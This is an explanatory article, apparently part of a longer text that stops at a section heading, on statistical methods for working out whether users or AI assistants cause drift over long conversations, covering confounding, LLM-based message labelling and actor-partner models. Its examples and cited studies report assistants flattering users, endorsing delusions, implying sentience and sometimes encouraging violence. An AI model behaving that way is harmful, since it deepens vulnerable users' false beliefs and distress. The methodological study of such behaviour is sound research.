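# Measuring how users and AI assistants influence each other over long conversations

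## What drift in a conversation is, and why its source is hard to find

Conversations between people and AI assistants can run to hundreds of messages, and either party may change along the way. A user may grow surer of an idea, an assistant may drop its reservations, or both may slide into a warmer or angrier tone. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have several methods for working out which party caused such a change. The difficulty for all of these methods is that each message responds to the one before it, so the user and the assistant influence each other's behaviour.

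In an invented example, a beekeeper tells an assistant that the hum of the hives seems to change a day before rain, and asks whether the idea is silly. The assistant calls it a perceptive observation and suggests keeping notes. A week later the beekeeper reports two matches with more confidence than they justify, and the assistant calls the idea a promising discovery. Forty messages later, the beekeeper plans to quit their job and patent a storm-warning device, and the assistant is drafting a letter to investors. If a rater scored each party's enthusiasm for the idea from 0 to 10, the beekeeper's score might have risen from 2 to 8 and the assistant's from 4 to 9.

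Those before-and-after scores fit three different accounts. The first is that the beekeeper would have ended up at the patent office even with a notebook in place of an assistant. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares this possibility with mutual influence, using the chat logs of people with delusions. The second is that the assistant led, and its praise would have carried a level-headed user along too. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) defends a version of this view, citing a formal simulation in which even a perfectly rational user can come to hold a false belief. The third is that each influenced the other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the assistant validates a belief, the user holds it more firmly and writes accordingly, and the assistant then bases its next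 reply partly on that firmer wording. The paper also concedes that causality is difficult to infer from the anecdotal reports that prompted the theory.

### Drift, mover and source

Drift is a lasting change, over the turns of a conversation, in a measured property of one speaker's messages or beliefs. The word "lasting" rules out a single excited message that the next one takes back. "Measured" matters as well, since the verdict can depend on the yardstick. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tracked how far an assistant leaned toward one of two opposed values, such as self-direction against security, while a second language model played the user. They computed net drift as the last score minus the first:

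ND = A_T − A_1

Here A_t is the lean at turn t, and T is the number of turns, which was ten in the experiments. When the user had no instruction to favour either value, an assistant running on the language model Qwen3-14B showed a net drift of −0.87, away from self-direction, even though its average lean over the whole conversation was toward self-direction. The scripted opening message had drawn a first reply that leaned strongly toward self-direction, and later replies settled at a milder lean. The net drift therefore reflected the strength of the first reply as much as anything that happened afterwards.

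Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, use a different yardstick. At each turn they compare the language model under test with a reference, GPT-4.1, that receives the same conversation:

D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

q_t is the tested system's probabilities for what comes next, given the conversation so far, and p_t is the reference's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. By this measure, a speaker can drift without changing at all if the reference would have changed.

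The mover is the speaker whose score changed. The source is the speaker whose behaviour caused the change, who may be the other speaker. If an assistant argues for a new tax but gives up that position after the user objects, the assistant is the mover and the user is the source. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in debates where people's opinions barely shifted while the assistant's stance moved closer to theirs. Someone who reads only the assistant's side of such a transcript will see an unstable assistant and may not check what the user wrote.

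Researchers who study human pairs use the term pseudo-unilaterality for the mistake of attributing to one person a measurement that two people influenced. *Dyadic Data Analysis* (Kenny, Kashy and Cook, 2006) gives the example of Harry, who rates on a questionnaire how much he likes Sally. Researchers tend to treat the rating as a fact about Harry alone because he gave it, although Sally's friendliness helped to produce it.

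The speaker who moves can also be the source of the drift, or both speakers may be partly responsible. In Liscio and colleagues' experiments, the assistant usually followed a user who pulled toward one value. When the researchers steered the assistant toward the opposite value, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether the user or the assistant was pushing for it. A user who prevails by pushing toward that leaning is therefore helped by the assistant's training.

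### Four pathways

Earlier messages can act on later ones along four routes, the same four that Mehta and colleagues distinguish:

- User → assistant: the beekeeper's growing confidence draws warmer praise.
- Assistant → user: the praise makes the beekeeper more confident.
- User → user: having announced a theory, the beekeeper stands by it.
- Assistant → assistant: having written "discovery" once, the assistant keeps to the word.

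The two routes from one speaker to the other are cross-influence, and the two that stay with one speaker are self-influence. Effects also travel along several routes in sequence. The word "discovery" at turn 10 can affect the assistant's reply at turn 30 directly, because it is still in the text that the assistant processes, or indirectly, because the beekeeper has picked it up and keeps repeating it.

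For any of these arrows, influence means a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, whose example is weight gain among college friends, writes it as a contrast between two potential outcomes. Carried over to a chat, the effect of the assistant's enthusiasm on the user's is

E[U_t(a) − U_t(a − 1)]

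where U_t(a) is the score that the user's message at turn t would get if the assistant's previous message had scored a, and E denotes the average. As an illustration, suppose that the beekeeper's next message would score 6.0 after a reply scoring 7, and 5.6 after a reply scoring 6. The effect is 0.4. But the beekeeper reads only one of the two replies, so nobody ever observes both numbers.

If the assistant influences the user, making it less flattering will leave beekeepers calmer. If it doesn't, the same change will affect only the assistant's half of the transcript.

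### Explanations that look like influence

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, start from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? A child might truthfully say yes because the friend's example is inspiring, because the two became friends through a shared taste for danger, or because they are both standing on a bridge that is falling down. Drift in a chat can have similar explanations.

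A shared topic can change how both parties write at once. Two people planning a funeral will both write sombrely, even if neither has saddened the other. Some topics seem to affect assistants in particular. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews work on persona drift, an assistant's gradual departure from the personality its maker specified, and reports that it is strongest in conversations that involve meta-reflection or vulnerable users. The paper also describes an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. So when an assistant drifts in a long conversation with a distressed user, the subject and the assistant's own earlier text may each cause some of the drift.

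Events outside the chat can also make the source of drift hard to find. Ogburn imagines two students, Cam and Sam, whose neighbourhood loses its grocery store and its gym to fast-food restaurants. Cam gains weight quickly and Sam some months later, which looks as though Cam influenced Sam. In the beekeeper's case, the event might be a newspaper article about animals that sense storms. The article makes the beekeeper more enthusiastic, the next message shows it, and the assistant replies with more enthusiasm too. The user does influence the assistant here, but the article caused the user's own change. A company may also replace the version of the assistant between two sessions, and the user may then adapt to a change that no message caused.

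Selection is harder to deal with, because users choose their assistants. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled assistants: one that affirmed their views, one that was neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming one. Political leaning also affects the choice. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered people two fact-checking assistants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, and 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. So if chat logs show users of a flattering assistant becoming more certain of their views, the reason may be that people who were already becoming more certain chose that assistant.

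Selection continues after the first message. Ogburn points out that similarity affects who becomes friends and also how long friendships last and how strong they are. Users can likewise end a chat at any time. Suppose 100 users start with a conviction of 4, 50 of them will rise to 6 and 50 will fall to 2, and nothing the assistant writes makes any difference. If 40 of the users who rise and 10 of those who fall are still chatting at turn 50, the average among those who remain is (40 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 5.2. A study of long conversations would report a rise of 1.2 points that is due entirely to which users left.

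Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot, in general, show whether one party influenced the other. In their set-up, each party has an unrecorded trait that affects both its behaviour and whether the two connect at all. A study of friends, or of chats, includes only connected pairs, and within those pairs one party's trait helps predict the other's. The assistant's praise at one turn can then predict the user's enthusiasm at the next even if the praise has no effect. Controlling for the user's earlier enthusiasm does not remove the problem, nor does assuming that every relation is linear. Researchers must either make strong assumptions or record the traits that drive the behaviour or the pairing. Recording them is easier for chats than for friendships in one respect, because the assistant's version and settings are often on record, though the user's reasons for opening the chat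 and staying in it seldom are.

Finally, scores fluctuate. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm mark, who will on average do less well in the final exam without having become any less able, because the first mark was partly due to luck that seldom repeats. Suppose that users' enthusiasm scores average 5, with equal spread at every turn and a correlation of 0.5 between a user's first and second messages. If a researcher picks out the users who opened at 1, their next message should score 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 5) = 3 on average, a rise of two points without any drift. *Regression toward the mean* warns that people readily take such changes for "a real drift". The same risk applies to chat logs that reach researchers because they ended in a crisis. Their last messages are extreme by selection, so the earlier ones will tend to look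 milder.

Fluctuation can also pass for stability. Dongre and colleagues found that divergence from their reference hovered around a steady level instead of climbing, and they looked for a force that pulls it back. To do so they fitted the change from one turn to the next against the current level,

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

and read a negative slope b as the restoring force, with the stable level at −a/b. For LLaMA-3.1-8B that level came out at 20.4, and at 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the goal. But scores that jump about a fixed average, each independent of the last, also produce a negative slope (of about −1), because a high score usually precedes a lower one. The absence of a climb over the turns is the sturdier part of the finding.

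### Only one side can be run again

Between two people, these problems would affect both directions of influence equally. But an assistant's next reply, unlike a person's, can be drawn again from the same history. Each reply is sampled from probabilities that depend on the text the assistant receives. That text normally includes the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deployed the assistant, and the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the system prompt comes before every message, though developers can also add instructions partway through.

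Anthropic's programming interface for its Claude assistants is stateless by default. It keeps nothing between requests, so the developer's software sends the full history every time. Anyone who has the history can therefore send it again, with or without changes. Anthropic's *Messages examples* explains that even the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Suppose a researcher draws 100 replies to the beekeeper's latest message, which is worded confidently, and 70 of them contain praise. The researcher then rewords the message hesitantly and draws another 100 replies, of which 40 contain praise (these numbers are again illustrative). The gap of 30 percentage points estimates how much the confident wording raised the chance of praise in that one reply.

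Researchers can't do this with the beekeeper, who cannot unread the word "discovery" and answer as if for the first time. They can only compare the beekeeper with other users who read something else, ideally with the wording each user sees assigned at random. This gives an average effect over many people and seldom shows what influenced a particular one. Evidence about what influenced the user therefore mostly has to come from many users, even though a single conversation can show what influenced the assistant.

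A transcript can also omit part of what the assistant received, because many consumer products add stored memory to the assistant's input. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two kinds for ChatGPT: details that the user has asked it to remember, and information that it draws from past chats, which OpenAI says can change over time. A researcher who re-runs a saved transcript without the stored memory is testing a somewhat different assistant from the one the user talked to. Memory also makes it harder to separate the user's influence from the assistant's, because a user who has chatted for months has already shaped the assistant before the transcript begins.

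## Scoring both speakers' messages on a common scale

To compare the user's behavior with the assistant's, researchers first turn every message into a number. The number can represent the message's stance (as in the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied), its emotion, its agreement with what the other party just wrote, or whether it endorses a false belief. These are all properties of text, so a rater can apply one scale to both speakers.

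Conviction and distress are harder to measure. The beekeeper may write "this will change farming" while privately giving the idea a one-in-five chance. Mehta and colleagues, who label whether each message endorses a delusion, acknowledge that their labels measure neither conviction nor distress. Together with preoccupation, these mainly distinguish a clinically serious delusion from an ordinary odd belief. Researchers have to ask the user about them, with a questionnaire before and after the conversation or short questions during it. The labels for the assistant's messages likewise describe its output, not an internal state.

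### From transcripts to labels

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published example of such scoring on harmful conversations. It uses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Mehta and colleagues later fitted their influence estimates to nearly the same messages.

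The team first wrote a codebook, a list of features to look for with rules for recognising each. They read samples of the logs, drafted 53 codes, tested them in three rounds of annotation and kept 28. Each code applies to one speaker, but several come in matching pairs. For instance, the rule for "demonstrates delusional thinking" is almost word for word the same for user and assistant. It covers impossible or extremely implausible beliefs that the writer seems to hold sincerely, and excludes fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology.

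The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to rate 391,562 messages on 28 codes, because there were too many to rate by hand. For each code, the model received the rule, some examples, the target message and the three messages before it, and returned a score from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a yes for most codes, but required at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

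They then checked the rater against people. For each code they drew ten messages that the rater had flagged and ten at random, 560 in total. Three members of the team judged each one without seeing the rater's verdict, and the majority decided:

| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater: yes | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Rater: no | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

Precision is the share of the rater's flags that people confirmed, 183/299 = 0.61. Recall is the share of people's yeses that the rater found, 183/191 = 0.96. Rater and people agreed on 436 of the 560 messages, or 78%, but two raters who flagged at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

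κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, which is (299/560)(191/560) + (261/560)(369/560) = 0.49. So κ = (0.78 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.57. A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters reached 0.61 among themselves, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters.

The recall figure is inflated because half of the sample consists of messages the rater had already flagged. Among the 280 random messages, people confirmed only 19 of the rater's 49 flags (a precision of 0.39), and the rater missed 6 of the 25 messages that people marked yes.

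Quality also varies a good deal from code to code:

| Code | Share of that speaker's messages | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Assistant brings in metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Assistant ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Assistant endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Assistant implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
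| User expresses non-romantic affinity | 21.6% | 5 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages of the 19 users' rates, which keeps the one user who supplied 31% of all messages from dominating them. The 37.5% for grand significance deserves little trust because people rejected most of the flags they checked, though they also disagreed with each other about that code (κ = 0.17). Twenty messages per code is a small sample for any of these figures.

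As an extra check on the most serious codes, two members of Moore and colleagues' team read every user message flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts. The team did not check every flagged assistant reply this way. Moore and colleagues report that assistants encouraged or facilitated violence after a third of the violent messages, but in the validation sample people confirmed only three of the ten flags for that behaviour. The team recommends using the tool only for broad statistics or to filter messages before people read them.

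### When the rater sees the other speaker's words

Moore and colleagues also found that once a user had expressed romantic interest, the assistant was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. This may be cross-influence, but the scoring method may also have inflated the figure. The rater saw the three messages before each reply, including the user's declaration, and so may have marked an ambiguous "I'm right here with you" as romantic. The rater was instructed to use earlier messages only to settle what the message being scored meant, but nobody knows how well it complied.

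Label leakage occurs when the content of one speaker's messages affects the other speaker's score. Suppose the assistant's replies do not depend on the user, but the rater adds 0.2 points to a reply's score for every point of enthusiasm in the message before it. A regression of the assistant's scores on the user's would then show an effect of 0.2 that comes entirely from the rater. Later messages can also affect a score. *DialogueRNN*, an emotion classifier reviewed in *Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2019), uses utterances both before and after the one it is classifying, so the user's reaction can affect the score of the reply that supposedly caused it. The classifier was correct on only 47.5% of utterances whose emotion differed from that of the previous utterance, and these are the ones a study of drift most needs to score correctly.

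Leakage can raise or lower measured influence. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used online comments with human labels to measure how much more likely a reply is to be toxic when the comment it answers is toxic. When human raters could see the earlier comment, the ratio rose from 2.48 to 3.36. When language models did the rating, showing them the earlier comment lowered the measured influence for all seven models tested, perhaps because a rude reply looks mild beside a ruder comment. The higher human figure may be an exaggeration, but it may also be nearer the truth, because some replies are recognisable as insults only in context.

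If a rater scores a whole transcript in one session, its earlier verdicts can influence its later ones in the same way. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, gave twelve language models items to judge either alone or after a run of mostly-yes or mostly-no verdicts. The run shifted the next verdict about five percentage points toward the run's majority, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items the language model was unsure about. A run of five verdicts had as large an effect as a run of fifty.

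Scoring each message alone, in a fresh session and in random order, keeps one speaker's messages from affecting the other's scores. It also makes the scores less accurate, because a message like "Yes, exactly" can't be scored without knowing what came before. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) had people judge whether film recommendations in a dialogue were relevant. Agreement between raters was κ = 0.53 with no context, 0.61 with some and 0.70 with all of it, and raters were more favourable without context. Showing them only the user's first message brought ratings close to those with the full dialogue. This approach suits studies of influence, because context that stays the same at every turn cannot create a false turn-by-turn link between the speakers. It will help less once a conversation has left its opening topic. Researchers can also score every message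 both with and without context and check whether the estimated influence appears both times.

### What noise does to estimates of influence

Even a blind rater makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random and the noisy score is the supposed cause, they pull the estimated effect toward zero:

b_observed = b × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e))

Var(U) is the real variance in the scores, and Var(e) is the variance due to error. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) derives this factor for experiments in which an effect depends on a noisily measured state, and the same factor applies in a simple regression. With a real variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, a true effect of 0.40 would be estimated as 0.32.

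Studies of influence rarely stop at a simple regression. To estimate the assistant's effect on a user's enthusiasm, they also control for the user's earlier enthusiasm, but they have only a noisy score of it. Two users with the same score may have written messages with quite different levels of enthusiasm. Because the assistant replied to the actual message, its reply contains information about the user's earlier enthusiasm that the score missed, and the regression attributes that information to the assistant's influence.

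The size of the error is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that the assistant has no effect on the user whatever, and put all true scores on a scale with variance 1. Let β be the user's self-influence, ρ the correlation between the user's true earlier score and the assistant's reply, and r the share of the user's score variance that is real. If the assistant's score is free of error, the regression gives the assistant a spurious effect of

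βρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

With invented values of β = 0.8, ρ = 0.6 and r = 0.7, this comes to 0.144 / 0.748, or 0.19. Collecting more data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false-positive rates can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate.

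The labels in the delusion logs are slightly less accurate for users than for assistants. Precision and recall were 0.67 and 0.80 for the user's delusional messages, and 0.75 and 0.82 for the assistant's. A regression therefore controls for the user's past messages slightly less well than for the assistant's, which would tend to inflate the assistant's apparent effect on the user. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats the labels as free of error. In general, the direction of the bias is hard to guess. *Cross‐lags and the unbiased estimation of life‐history and demographic parameters*, which simulates animal populations, shows that it depends on how the variables affect each other over time.

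Errors that follow the structure of a conversation are worse still. Yue and Vance found that the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word "you" as toxic, and 51% of those with four or more uses of it. Replies deep in a thread address people more often. So by Haiku's labels toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of depth, while by human labels it fell by 0.12. A high kappa offers no protection, since the authors prove that a rater with κ = 0.9 could report anything from a fall of 1.30 points to a rise of 1.65. (Haiku did not over-flag "you" in the chatbot dialogues they tested, but a rater of some other property might have a similar habit.)

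Researchers can correct for such errors if people label a random sample of the same messages. For a simple average the correction is

corrected average = rater's average on all messages + (people's average − rater's average) on the sample

For example, if the rater flags 30% of all messages, and in the sample that people also labeled it flags 31% while they flag 20%, the corrected figure is 30 + (20 − 31) = 19%. Similar corrections exist for regressions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that replacing the rater's labels with human ones where they exist is not enough, because the errors in the other messages remain.

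The sample of messages that people label has to suit the question. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) advises that people should label without seeing the outcome, which in a conversation means without seeing the other speaker's next message. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests labelling 5–10% of the material, which for the delusion logs would be at least 19,500 messages. Yue and Vance ruled out Haiku's false rise with only a thousand human labels, drawn mostly from the comments that most affected the slope and were hardest to predict. Where human labels are unavailable, some statistical models estimate the error from the scores themselves. One such model, described in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (2026), splits each score into a stable trait, a part that carries over from one occasion to the next, and measurement error.

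### Signed and absolute change

The average size of a speaker's change, |after − before|, is a misleading measure of who moved more because it counts noise as movement. If nobody changes and each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the average absolute change is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. If σ is 1.5 points for the user's rambling messages and 0.5 for the assistant's tidy ones, the user will seem to have moved by 1.7 points and the assistant by 0.6, even when neither has changed.

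When scores differ only because of random rating error, the signed change (after − before) averages to zero. Real movements in opposite directions also cancel, so if half of all users grow surer and half grow more doubtful by the same amount, the mean change is zero. The researcher can detect these movements from the variance of the changes, after subtracting the part due to rating error. If the errors in the two scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, that part is 2σ². Scoring the same messages twice gives an estimate of σ, but it covers only the random part of the rater's error.

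Counting change toward the other speaker as positive reintroduces noise, although it seems to solve the cancellation problem. Suppose the user and assistant both stay at 5, but the rater mistakenly scores the user's first message 6 and correctly scores the last one 5. The user appears to have moved one point toward the assistant. If the rater had mistakenly scored the first message 4, the user would also have appeared to move toward the assistant. This is regression toward the mean, as with the student's midterm mark, and *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) reproduces it in simulated data from measurement error alone. It is safer to fix the direction in advance, using either a separate measurement or the side each speaker was assigned in a debate.

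### When the same score means different things

An enthusiasm score of 8 probably means that a user has become excited, but an assistant with the same score may be writing as it does to everyone. In the delusion logs, the average assistant praised or encouraged the user in 65% of its messages, so we can infer little about any particular idea from one more compliment. Assistants may also write longer messages than users, which gives a rater more chances to flag something. So although assistants endorsed a delusion in 29.4% of their messages and users in 15.5% of theirs, the assistants weren't necessarily twice as delusional.

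Comparing each speaker with their own usual level avoids the worst problems of scoring both speakers on a common scale. So does asking both the same neutral question at set points, such as "How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the hum of a hive predicts rain?" Their answers can be compared directly, without a rater having to interpret tone. Moore and colleagues cite work by Geng and colleagues that used before-and-after questions of this kind and found that language models responded to a moral dilemma substantially differently after ten rounds of discussion. The assistant can answer in a copy of the conversation, so the question doesn't affect the original, but a user who has to name a probability every ten messages may start to think more carefully than they otherwise would.

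### Choosing the unit of time

To turn the scores into a series, the researcher must decide what counts as one step. If each exchange is one step, and the researcher uses exchange 1 to predict exchange 2, the assistant will tend to look more influential than it is. The messages run user 1, assistant 1, user 2, assistant 2, so the assistant's first message is one step from the user's second, while the user's first is three steps from the assistant's second. This analysis also ignores the user's most immediate effect, that of user 2 on assistant 2, because it falls within one exchange.

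Counting every message on a joint timeline restores the missing link, but it discounts a speaker's influence on themselves more than the other speaker's influence on them. If influence halves with each message, the other speaker's last message counts at half strength and the speaker's own last message at a quarter. Mehta and colleagues instead count each speaker's messages separately. When they predict a user's message, one step is one user message, and everything the assistant wrote since the previous user message enters as a single input. A speaker's own last message and the other's reply to it are then both one step back.

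ChatGPT exports a conversation as a tree rather than a single sequence, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. Moore and colleagues followed one branch through each tree, so their series leaves out replies that the user read, disliked and regenerated, though these may well have affected what the user wrote next.

Clock time matters mostly for the user. After an eight-hour gap, the assistant works from the same text as before, whereas the beekeeper has slept and perhaps talked to a sceptical neighbour. Measuring time in hours would account for this, but 8 of the 19 delusion logs came as PDF or Word files without timestamps. Mehta and colleagues measure time in turns and reset accumulated influence to zero at the start of each conversation, even though a user who starts a new chat on Tuesday may well remember praise from Monday's chat.

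## Actor-partner models: own effects, partner effects and pair effects

Ordinary regression assumes that the rows of data are unrelated apart from what the predictors explain. If each row holds one speaker's message scores, the two speakers in a conversation break that assumption. They are what Kenny and colleagues call non-independent, meaning that their scores are more alike, or more different, than the scores of two people from different pairs.

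Kenny and colleagues list four sources of non-independence, all of which can occur in chats. Compositional effects are similarities that existed before the pair met, and common fate is a shared outside cause. Neither involves influence between the speakers. In a partner effect, something about one member changes the other's outcome. In mutual influence, the two outcomes affect each other. A raw correlation between the user's scores and the assistant's combines all four.

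Ignoring non-independence also distorts significance tests, in a direction that depends on the question. Suppose 100 conversations give 200 scores, and the two scores in a conversation correlate at 0.5. If researchers ask whether enthusiasm is higher in chats about the user's own inventions, a predictor that has the same value for both speakers, the true standard error is √(1 + 0.5) = 1.22 times what they would get by treating the 200 scores as independent, so they will report too many effects. If they ask instead whether users are more enthusiastic than assistants, the true standard error is only √(1 − 0.5) = 0.71 times the naive one, so they will miss real differences. Kenny (2015), in *Dyadic Analysis*, advises researchers with fewer than about 35 pairs to assume non-independence without testing for it, because the test would be too weak. That advice would apply to the delusion logs that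 Moore and colleagues scored, which came from 19 users.

### One equation for each member

The actor-partner interdependence model takes the pair as its unit and has an equation for each member. *The effect of depression on quality of life in infertile couples* uses it to relate each spouse's quality of life to that spouse's own depression and to the other's. For any pair,

Y_1 = c_1 + a_1·X_1 + p_1·X_2 + e_1

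Y_2 = c_2 + a_2·X_2 + p_2·X_1 + e_2

X_1 is the first member's predictor (depression, for the couples) and Y_1 is the same member's outcome (quality of life). The actor effect a_1 is the change in Y_1 for each extra point on X_1, with the other member's predictor held fixed. The partner effect p_1 is the change in Y_1 for each extra point on the other member's predictor, with X_1 held fixed. The constant is c_1, and the error e_1 is the part of Y_1 that the predictors don't explain.

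The two equations can have different coefficients only if the members are distinguishable, meaning that researchers can tell them apart by some meaningful fact. Twins and pen pals are usually indistinguishable in this sense, so researchers give both members the same actor effect and the same partner effect. Kenny and colleagues' examples of distinguishable pairs include a waiter and a customer, and a pet owner and a pet. A user and an assistant are clearly distinguishable too.

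In an invented study, novice beekeepers each spend an afternoon with a mentor, discussing whether the hum of a hive predicts rain. Both rate their belief in the idea from 0 to 10 before and after. Sorting the pairs by their earlier ratings gives these averages:

| Novice before | Mentor before | Novice after | Mentor after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
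| 6 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Novices who start four points higher end 2 points higher, whichever kind of mentor they have, so their actor effect is 2/4 = 0.5. Novices whose mentor starts four points higher end 1.2 points higher, a partner effect of 0.3. The same subtractions for the mentors give an actor effect of 0.8 and a partner effect of 0.1. With the constants filled in, the equations are

novice after = 1.0 + 0.5 × novice before + 0.3 × mentor before + error

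mentor after = 0.4 + 0.8 × mentor before + 0.1 × novice before + error

Point for point, a mentor's belief moves the novice three times as much as a novice's belief moves the mentor.

Each equation must include both predictors because pairs seldom form at random. Novices who half believe in the hum may seek out mentors who do too. If the initial ratings correlate at 0.6 and have the same spread, regressing the novice's final belief on the mentor's initial rating alone would give a coefficient of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, twice the true partner effect of 0.3.

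The errors in the two equations can also be correlated. Suppose the equations predict that a novice who started at 6 will end at 4.6 and a mentor who started at 2 will end at 2.6, but they end at 5.4 and 3.3. Both scores might be higher than predicted because it began to rain while the two stood beside a hive. *Application of the dyadic data analysis in behavioral medicine research*, which applies the model to anxiety and marital satisfaction, treats a correlation between the two predictors as a probable compositional effect, and a correlation between the errors as non-independence that the model has not explained. In a study of chats, correlated errors might come from a shared topic, or from influence during the conversation that the starting scores do not capture.

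Researchers can also interpret the actor effect (a) and the partner effect (p) together. The course notes *Actor Partner Interdependence Model (APIM)* give the example of a parent and child on a trivia team, where the child enjoys the game more when the child plays well and less when the parent does. If the two effects are equal and opposite (a + p = 0), only the gap between their performances matters to the child. If the effects are equal (a = p), only their combined performance matters. In a chat, adding the product X_1·X_2 to both equations would show whether an enthusiastic assistant has more effect on a user who is already enthusiastic. For questions about similarity, Kenny recommends using the absolute difference between the two scores instead of the product.

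### Replacing the mentor with an assistant

Now suppose that every novice talks to the same assistant instead, with the same version and the same system prompt, and that the assistant's starting lean toward the idea is 6. The partner's column reads 6 in every row, and the novice's equation becomes

novice after = 1.0 + 0.5 × novice before + 0.3 × 6 + error = 2.8 + 0.5 × novice before + error

The study can estimate only the 2.8. It cannot determine whether the assistant contributed 1.8 of it or whether novices would have reached the same belief with a notebook, and more conversations would only make the estimate of 2.8 more precise. The study can still estimate users' effect on the assistant, because novices differ in their starting beliefs and the assistant's replies can be regressed on those beliefs. Such a study may well find that users influence the assistant and report no effect of the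 assistant on users, even though it could not have detected one.

If the assistant's version and prompt are the same in every conversation, its first replies differ only because of what the users wrote and chance in sampling. A regression that uses the first reply as the assistant's starting score will therefore count some of the users' influence as the assistant's.

Random assignment solves this problem because it removes the compositional effect. Researchers can randomly give half the users an assistant whose system prompt calls for warm encouragement and the other half one with a neutral prompt, then code X as 1 or 0. If users end at 5.1 on average with the encouraging prompt and 4.3 with the neutral one, the prompt's partner effect is 0.8. This estimate is for the prompt as a whole, though. An encouraging prompt may also produce longer replies and fewer questions, and the 0.8 includes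 any effect those have on the user.

Researchers who have only existing logs can use scores for individual turns. An assistant's enthusiasm varies between messages even if its version never changes, so researchers can use its score at one turn to predict the user's score at the next. This makes the actor-partner model a cross-lagged one. The assistant's earlier message was partly a response to the user, so the equation has to control for what the user had already written.

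Another difficulty is that assistants lack the kind of trait that these models usually take as a predictor. *The Positive Effects of Trait Emotional Intelligence during a Performance Review Discussion* applies the model to managers and their subordinates, with each person's emotional intelligence as a predictor. A manager carries that trait from one review to the next. An assistant's nearest equivalent is the combination of its version, system prompt and settings. A questionnaire score would describe only that combination, and may no longer hold once the company replaces the version or a developer rewrites the prompt. A study should therefore record all three, since one product name can cover several combinations.

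Users who share an assistant are also non-independent of each other, even if they never meet. Kenny and colleagues make the same point about two patients of one physician. They call this a one-with-many design, and give the example of a study in which eight confederates of the researchers each talk to ten participants. Replace the confederates with eight assistant versions, and a suitable equation for user i of version j is

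Y_ij = c + a·X_ij + p·Z_j + v_j + e_ij

Z_j is a measured property of the version, such as how often it praises bad ideas in a standard test. The term v_j covers everything else about the version that affects all its users alike. Leaving it out makes the effect of Z_j look more certain than it is. With n users in total, m per version, and a share ρ of the remaining variance lying between versions, the study is worth only

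n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent users for estimating p. If ρ is 0.1, the 80 participants are worth 80/1.9 = 42. Raising the number of users per version from 10 to 1,000 makes the total 8,000, but they are worth only 79. However many users take part, the figure can't exceed 8/0.1 = 80, so a study of what praise does to users in general needs more versions. If the question is only which of two particular versions makes users more certain, and users are assigned to them at random, v_j is unnecessary.

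### Crossing users with assistants

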